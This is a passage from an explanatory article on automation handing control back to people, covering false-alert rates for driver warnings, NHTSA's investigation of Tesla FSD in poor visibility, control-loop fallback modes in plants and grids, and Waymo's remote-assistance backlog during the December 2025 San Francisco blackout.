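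This alarm grows more urgent as time runs out, not as the machine's confidence falls. The car may be driving just as well in the 29th second as in the first. A driver could wrongly take the growing urgency to mean that the steering is getting worse, but that would probably do no harm.

*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (2026) studied how to spread out the message. Some viewers saw all of it at once, while others saw the explanation and instructions appear later in a seven-second period. The second group looked at the message fewer times, which may only mean that there was less to look at. The viewers were watching recorded video and had no car to control, so the experiment can't show which version leads to better takeovers.

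### When most alerts are false

In all these experiments, drivers met many problems in a short drive. Problems are rare on the road, which changes how useful an alert is.

Suppose a car's automation performs badly in 1 minute of every 1,000. A detector catches 95% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, that gives:

| | Bad minutes | Good minutes | Total |
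|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are true, or 8.7%. In general, if p is the share of minutes that are bad, h the share of bad minutes that the detector catches and f the share of good minutes that it flags, then:

share of alerts that are true = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Someone who drives for an hour a day would get a false alert every day or two and a true one about every two and a half weeks. The detector would miss a bad minute about once a year.

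Catching every bad minute would raise the share of alerts that are true to only 9.1%. Cutting false alerts from 1% of good minutes to 0.1% would raise it to almost half. The false-alert rate matters far more here than the catch rate because good minutes are so common.

A false alert at Level 2 only makes the driver look at the road, where they should be looking anyway. But if drivers have looked up for a few hundred alerts and found nothing wrong nine times out of ten, they may stop looking up, or turn the alert off if the car allows it.

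That lesson can be badly wrong on some days. Suppose that in thick fog the automation performs badly in 1 minute of every 10. If the detector works as well in fog as elsewhere, 91% of its alerts there will be true, but a driver who has learned on clear days to ignore alerts may ignore these too.

The calculation treats every minute separately, but real alerts come in clusters. A foggy valley might set off one long alert that would appear as ten in the table. Clustering makes the alerts less of a nuisance than the raw figures suggest, but it doesn't change the share of flagged minutes that are false.

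### Saving the chime for stronger evidence

A designer can reduce false alerts by raising the detector's alert threshold, but the detector will then miss more bad minutes. Suppose the detector gives each minute a score, and the scores of good and bad minutes follow two bell curves of equal width. If the designer raises the threshold until half the alerts are true, the detector catches 79% of the bad minutes instead of 95%.

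A graded alarm uses both thresholds. The car shows a yellow icon when the score passes the lower one, and sounds a chime when it passes the higher one. Over the same 100,000 minutes:

| What the driver gets | Bad minutes | Good minutes | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chime | 79 | 79 | 50% |
| Yellow icon only | 16 | 920 | 1.7% |
| Nothing | 5 | 98,901 | 0.005% |

The chime now sounds about once every ten and a half hours of driving, whereas a single alarm at the lower threshold would sound every hour and a half. Half the chimes are true alarms, so a driver has good reason to respond to each one.

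The drawback is that 16 bad minutes get only the icon. A minute with the icon is about 17 times as likely to be bad as an average minute, but the icon is still false 98% of the time, and few people would keep responding to it. Grading adds no new information, but it reserves interruptions for the cases with the strongest evidence and still shows the weaker evidence to a driver who happens to be looking.

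The threshold should also depend on what the driver can do with the alert. If an unobtrusive icon ten seconds before a bend gives an attentive driver time to slow down, many false alerts may be acceptable. A chime half a second before a crash leaves the driver too little time to respond, even if it is always right.

### What a continuous display costs in attention

A continuous display avoids setting a threshold, because the driver sees the score itself and decides how low is too low. But somebody has to look at it. If a driver reads the display every T seconds, and each reading takes 0.8 seconds away from the road, then:

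share of time spent looking at the display = 0.8 / T

average delay before noticing a sudden drop = T / 2

| Reads the display every | Time spent looking at it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4% | 10 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 8% | 5 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 20% | 2 seconds |

The driver has to look twice as often to halve the delay, and at 30 metres per second, the car covers 24 metres during each look. A continuous display therefore works well for slow changes, such as snow getting heavier over several minutes, but poorly for sudden ones, such as a camera suddenly facing the sun.

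In *Automation Transparency* (Kunze et al., 2019), people in a simulator did a visual search task while the car drove, and an instrument display showed the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. They adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, and they knew more about the situation before critical events and took over more safely than without the display. But the display also increased their workload and made them worse at the search task.

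Doing worse at another task matters little in a Level 2 car, because the driver shouldn't be doing one. But people buy a Level 3 system so that they can do something else, and a display they have to check every few seconds takes away much of that freedom. Designers can instead put the signal at the edge of vision or in the seat, so that the driver notices a change without looking for it. The signal would have to be noticeable when it matters and easy to ignore for the rest of the journey, which brings back the problem of false alerts.

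Drivers may also look less often than assumed in the table. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less closely. If that extends to uncertainty displays, the drivers who trust the automation most will be the slowest to notice the bar falling, even though they most need to see it.

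### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has an open investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warned drivers in time. FSD steers and controls speed on city streets as well as motorways, but it is a Level 2 system. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras were working poorly. NHTSA calls this the degradation detection system.

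NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. At that stage, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility.

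On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then the alleged defect had changed to the one described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026): the system fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded it and fails to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA now counted nine crashes, still with one death, and about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

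In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert of this kind would appear in a log as a warning, but the driver could do nothing with it.

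Tesla has changed the software since the fatal crash on 28 November 2023. It reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented any of the three, and it apparently did not expect the update to affect the other six.

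When it upgraded the case, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspected there were more than the nine crashes. Tesla had described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents.

The nine crashes can't show how often the warnings fail, because they don't include the times when FSD gave an alert in fog and the driver took over, or when it gave no alert and the driver noticed anyway. To judge the detector, NHTSA needs the equivalent of all four cells in the false-alert table, and it has asked Tesla for that data.

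### A warning that lost its chime

That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. In another, NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asked for any tests of how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Tesla's reasons are not public. False alerts would be an obvious motive, since a designer might well reduce a chime to an icon if it were usually wrong. The letter also asks about changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases.

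An alert without a chime works only if the driver looks at the screen, and low sun can make a screen harder to read while also affecting the cameras. But the letter doesn't say that the change contributed to any of the crashes. The fatal one happened the year before, so the change can't have contributed to it.

NHTSA also asked about the separate parts of the time budget: how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. For each crash, the agency asked for the number of visibility alerts, sorted into visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and "non-driver facing" ones. The last category suggests that the car may sometimes record a problem without alerting the driver.

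NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or may not have known that they were responsible for intervening. A better alert could fix the first problem but would do less for the second, because drivers' understanding of their role depends on what they have heard about the system. In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. A driver who believes that post has a reason to ignore a yellow icon in fog. Topka (2025), who runs NHTSA's defects office, had already raised the concern in an email that a planned FSD feature would encourage drivers to rely on the system too much.

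The agency also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching what cameras miss. That may be true, but Electrek was guessing from the title, which is the only part that is public.

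Most of Tesla's side of the case is also not public. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of one earlier reply, so there is no public version. Tesla's answer about the chime was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those about the individual crashes and false detections.

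As of 5 December 2026, Tesla's answers were not public, and NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the investigation. The defect is still only alleged. It is also not publicly known how often the chime used to sound, or how often it was correct.

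## Handing back control in power plants, grids and driverless fleets

A driver supervises one car, but operators in a plant's control room may supervise hundreds of control loops. Each loop measures one quantity, such as a temperature, and moves a valve or motor to hold it at a target called the setpoint. Plant operators often have minutes to respond, while a driver has seconds. But they first have to find the loop that has handed back control, and a single fault can make many loops hand back control at once.

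### Choosing a fallback

Bainbridge recommended shutting the process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and otherwise stabilising it. A person can do either job only if the failure unfolds slowly enough. If the process can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down by hand. If the failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, however much that costs. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the harm would be unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

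Between those speeds, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought. This takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator. If a response requires more actions than a person can complete in the time available, the automation should do some of them.

Bainbridge's example of a system that can fail within seconds is a pressurised water reactor, so automatic systems have to stop the chain reaction. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6% of the heat it produces at full power, or 180 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 3,000, and pumps have to carry that heat away for days. The reactor therefore needs a long period of stabilising, in which operators have time to think.

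In a chemical plant, how quickly a process stops depends on the equipment. Closing the fuel valve puts out a furnace in moments, but a reaction that produces its own heat may continue after the feed stops. Restarting a whole plant can also mean days of lost production, so operators have a reason to keep a process running when they have doubts about it.

Shutdown is no use as a fallback for a power grid, because a blackout is what the operators are trying to prevent. Generators have to match demand at every moment, and when they fall short they slow down, so the grid's frequency drops. At first it drops at a rate of

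df/dt = f₀ × P / 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency, P is the missing power as a share of the generating capacity still running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could replace their full output. With f₀ = 50 hertz, H = 4 seconds and 5% of the power missing, the frequency falls by 0.31 hertz per second. If automatic switches start to disconnect customers at 49 hertz, they will act after about three seconds unless other generators respond first.

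No operator can choose a response in three seconds, so people take over after the automatic switching, when they have minutes to replace the used reserves and perhaps hours to reconnect customers. The switching has just rearranged the grid, so they need to know what it did as well as what failed.

### How a control loop drops to manual

Industrial controllers have a standard way of handing back control. A temperature sensor typically sends its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A current well outside that range suggests the sensor is broken, and the controller may then "shed" from automatic to manual mode. In manual, the controller stops responding to the temperature, and the operator adjusts its output.

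*A complex DCS quandary* (2024), a column in the trade magazine *Control*, explains the reason for holding a heater's fuel steady when a sensor breaks. If the broken sensor's reading jumps to the top of the scale, a controller that acted on it would cut off the fuel to a heater that was working normally.

The column also describes how this design nearly destroyed a heater. During a busy start-up at a refinery, the heating value of the fuel gas varied widely, and the measured temperature went off the top of its scale. The controller switched to manual without anyone noticing and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising.

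A rule meant for false high readings had responded to a real one. According to the column, many controllers now shed by default as soon as a reading passes the top of the configured range, even if the sensor can still measure accurately beyond it. The "use uncertain as good" option prevents this but is off by default. A technician who replaces a sensor from 1999 with a 2024 model can therefore change when the loop sheds without touching the controller. The column is one engineer's account and gives no figures for how often this happens.

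A loop's settings determine what it does after shedding. Rockwell Automation's *Processing Faults* describes a controller that disables its automatic modes when the measurement is bad and normally switches to manual. According to Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings*, engineers can choose whether a loop with a faulty output holds its last output or uses a preset one, and whether it changes mode. They can also make the change last until someone resets it.

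Many control systems store two modes for each loop. *Mode Structure* (Blevins, 2012) calls the mode the operator requested the target mode, and the mode the loop can achieve the actual mode. A difference between them is a useful sign that the loop has changed mode by itself. But a manual from the equipment maker Yokogawa describes an option that changes the target mode to manual when the measurement goes bad. The two modes then match, so an operator who compares them sees no sign of the change.

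### A smooth transfer that nobody feels

Engineers try to make these transfers "bumpless". When a loop goes from automatic to manual, its output stays exactly where it was. For the return to automatic, McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives a formula for the starting bias:

b = m − K·e

Here m is the output the operator had set by hand, e is the error (the difference between the setpoint and the measurement), K is how strongly the controller responds to that error, and b is the bias. The controller's first output is K·e + b, which equals m. If the operator has left a valve 40% open, the error is 5 degrees, and K is 2% per degree, then the bias is 30%. The controller starts at 10% + 30% = 40%, so the valve does not jump.

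In the earlier overheating-tank example, bumpless transfer kept the valve 90% open, giving the operator about 14 minutes before damage instead of two. But the jump it prevented would also have been a cue to the operator. The tank was 0.1°C above target after one minute and 0.4°C after two. The alarm, set at 5°C above target, sounded after seven minutes, leaving about seven to respond. An alarm on the change of mode would have given the operator the full 14 minutes.

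If the fault had stopped growing just before the transfer, the valve, held in position, would have supplied the right amount of cooling. The temperature would have stayed on target until the load next changed, perhaps hours later and on another shift.

Returning to automatic control can also cause confusion. Brian Hrankowsky, the engineer whose question McMillan was answering, had found that "bumpless" had two meanings in his plants. It usually meant that the setpoint moves to match the current measurement before the controller takes over, but in rare cases it meant that the setpoint stays where it was.

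Suppose a heater should run at 400°C but has drifted to 450°C in manual. When the operator switches to automatic, the common version of the controller holds 450°C, while the rare one begins to bring the temperature down. Neither version makes the valve jump, so an operator who has moved between plants could easily expect the wrong one. McMillan recommends choosing between them according to what the process and its operators need.

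### One sensor, several modes

Control loops often share sensors, and a fault in one sensor can affect each loop differently. According to Yokogawa's manual, a loop that loses its measurement can fall back to manual control, while a loop that loses a setpoint supplied by another part of the system can fall back to automatic control using a setpoint that a user entered.

Suppose a flow meter measures the feed entering a reactor at 100 litres per minute, and a second loop adds half as much of another chemical.

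| Loop | What it uses the meter for | After the meter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | Its measurement | Manual, with the valve held still |
| Additive flow | Its setpoint, half the feed flow | Automatic, with a fixed setpoint of 50 litres per minute |
| Feed tank level | Nothing directly, but it sets the target for the feed flow | Can no longer move the feed valve |
| Reactor temperature | Nothing | Automatic, as before |

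At first both flows stay where they were. Then the supply pressure drops and the feed falls to 80 litres per minute, but the additive stays at 50, which is 25% too much. The additive loop looks healthy because it is in automatic and exactly on its setpoint, and the meter that would have shown the falling feed has failed.

Ten loops with three modes each have 59,049 combinations of modes, far more than the combinations that made a car's four functions hard to learn. However, a plant with 200 sensors has only 200 possible single-sensor failures. Engineers can work out in advance which loops each failure would affect and describe it in one message, such as "feed meter failed: feed valve held, additive no longer follows feed". Separate alarms would leave the operator to work out the cause from its effects. Bainbridge wanted some form of automatic alarm analysis in plants with many loops, and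 warned that a mass of flashing red lights would only confuse people.

### Guidance for nuclear control rooms

Each operator at a nuclear plant is likely to have to supervise more automation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a typical plant's operating and maintenance costs. Designers of small modular reactors hope to run them with fewer people, which the commission has identified as a potential safety issue.

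Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does while it is running, for example by taking over a task when the operator is overloaded and giving it back later. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the literature, consulted specialists and visited a plant designer developing such systems. They found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise and recover from failures, though research on this was limited. The systems worked better when they followed the etiquette of a human crew. O'Hara and Higgins found little detailed guidance for designers, and they say research still needs working adaptive systems.

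A control system can also change its behaviour because part of it has broken. In *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) found that such degradation was common and examined how failures in a digital feedwater system, which controls the water supply for making steam, would affect operators. In July 2020, the commission added guidance based on this work to its general guidelines for control-room interfaces. It published the supporting report, *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, by O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, in December 2025.

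The commission's reviewers can use this guidance to check whether a design lets operators detect and manage a degraded control system. This test is more demanding than checking the system's reliability, because a control loop can switch to manual exactly as designed and still leave the operator misunderstanding the situation.

The displays can also fail. Bainbridge worried that operators used to computer displays would struggle if they lost them in an emergency, and thought it sensible to wire the main readings directly to the panel. Bye, Gran and colleagues, in *Digital I&C Safety Assurance and Human Performance*, describe experiments on a modern form of this problem, in which operators have to switch from digital controls to an analogue backup.

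### Who should trigger the transfer

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), a study for NASA, compared ways of starting transfers of control between a person and a computer. Seventeen students ran a simulated plant. They kept two reservoirs at safe levels, clicked on bars that turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. In some sessions the student decided when the computer should take over the gauges, and in others it took over when the student's performance fell below a threshold. A tone and a label marked each change the computer made.

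Montgomery counted a mode error whenever a student tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling.

| Who switched the automation on | Who switched it off | Screen updates in automation | Mode errors per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 19 | 1.4% |
| Computer | Student | 53 | 6.1% |
| Computer | Computer | 30 | 9.4% |

Students made far fewer mode errors when they controlled the transfers than when the computer did, even though the computer announced its transfers. Montgomery attributes this to the difference between being told about a change and taking part in it.

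The difference between the last two rows is less clear. Multiplying the two columns gives about 3.2 errors per session when the student switched the automation off and 2.8 when the computer did, so the two conditions had similar numbers of errors, but they occurred in less automated time in one of them. Many of the errors may have come right after a switch, when the student was already reaching for a key, which would reflect slowness rather than a false belief.

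These errors were also harmless, since the computer was dealing with the gauge anyway. The opposite mistake, leaving a gauge alone because the operator thinks the computer is handling it, matters more in a real plant. Students caught fewer high gauges when the computer handed the task back (87% compared with 92%), but they also had to watch the gauges themselves for longer, so confusion may not be the reason.

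In a second experiment with 18 students, the computer sounded a tone to recommend a transfer, and the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the recommendation, the mode label changed from white through blue, green and yellow to red. The proportion of mode errors was lower with this method than when the computer took over the gauges by itself. Errors also fell when the computer waited for performance to keep getting worse instead of acting as soon as performance crossed the threshold.

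A loop that sheds on a bad reading works like the automatic transfers in Montgomery's experiment, because the operator learns of the change only after it has happened. The loop cannot delay the change until the operator approves it, since it no longer has a measurement to control by. But it could hold its output and keep signalling until the operator confirms the new mode, which would at least make the operator take part. It is unclear whether this would work for an operator with 300 loops, because the students in the experiment had only one task that could be transferred.

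### Asking the operator before giving up

*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, extends the idea of a recommendation. In their design, automation that reaches a limit keeps control of the task and asks the operator a question. It first detects that it needs help, then determines whether, when and how to ask, monitoring how busy the operator is so that it can choose a good moment. The operator answers, and the automation carries out the solution. The level of detail stays the same each time so that operators know what to expect.

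In an example from air traffic control, two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, which is too close. The best solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this takes it within 2.5 miles of a neighbouring controller's airspace, which the automation has no authority to arrange. A left turn needs no permission but makes the flight longer. The automation therefore prompts the human controller, who has to answer before the aircraft reaches the point where it must turn.

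The controller only has to make one decision, not take over the traffic. The left turn is also an obvious default if the controller doesn't answer. Automation this capable does not yet exist in air traffic control, so Nylin and colleagues scripted the aircraft's movements in a simulator to work out the design. The scenario shows how the exchange could go, but not whether controllers would understand it or answer in time.

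The design also depends on the automation detecting when it has reached its limit. That may be harder for a learned controller, which is trained on data instead of following rules written by engineers. A conventional loop can at least check whether a current is between 4 and 20 milliamps. A learned controller for a grid might receive valid readings from every sensor, but in a combination absent from its training data, and issue a poor command without indicating any uncertainty. Neither Montgomery nor Nylin and colleagues studied learned grid controllers or grid operators, so their results don't show how well those operators would notice the problem or take over.

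### When a whole fleet asks at once

Waymo's driverless taxis request advice from remote staff but can reject it, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff answer specific requests and do not watch the cars continuously or drive them. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

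Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that the first lights failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of those stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car. Waymo says not all of the stops were at dark traffic lights, so dividing them by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

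For a single car, stopping to ask is a cautious fallback. A simplified model shows why it works so badly for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share a remote team that can answer 2,400 requests an hour, and each car stands still until it gets an answer. If every moving car makes r requests an hour and W cars are waiting, the queue settles where new requests match answers:

r × (800 − W) = 2,400, so W = 800 − 2,400/r

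This holds once r is above 3. Below that, the team keeps up.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars waiting at any time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 4 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The system can just handle three requests an hour, but at four, a quarter of the fleet is stopped in the road. These numbers are invented, but any fleet that waits for people has such a threshold. Real conditions can be worse than the model because stopped cars cause congestion, which may prompt more requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Answering one car's request does not help if the car in front is still waiting.

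Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The cars followed their design, but that design included the rule that they wait for an answer. If the cars had treated the intersection as a four-way stop after 30 seconds without an answer, the queue would have stayed short, but they would have crossed without the check Waymo wanted, in the conditions where it was supposed to matter.

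The disruption also affected people who had no role in supervising the cars. At a hearing in March 2026, summarised by San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), the city heard that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo also said that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. First responders moved at least two of the cars themselves, and the city's emergency management director complained that they were becoming "a default roadside assistance" (quoted by Gioino, 2026, in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

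The authority's summary also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is probably a misreading of the 1,593 stops, since Waymo counted only 829 cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes let staff treat the power cut as one event instead of hundreds of separate requests, much like an alarm that identifies the failed sensor. But if someone marks the wrong area, every car in it will have the same wrong information.

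Remote workers' answers need to be correct as well as fast. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Someone who joins only when a car sends a question hasn't seen what happened earlier on the road, so they can't check the question against it.

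Fleets can also stop together without any queue of questions. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, in places including overpasses and elevated roads. Recovery crews that can help a single stopped car cannot quickly reach 100 at once.

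The published accounts of both incidents cover where the cars were and how long they stood still, but not what the remote staff saw, how they chose which car to help first, or whether they knew what each car was waiting for. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can tell how close a fleet is to its threshold on an ordinary day.
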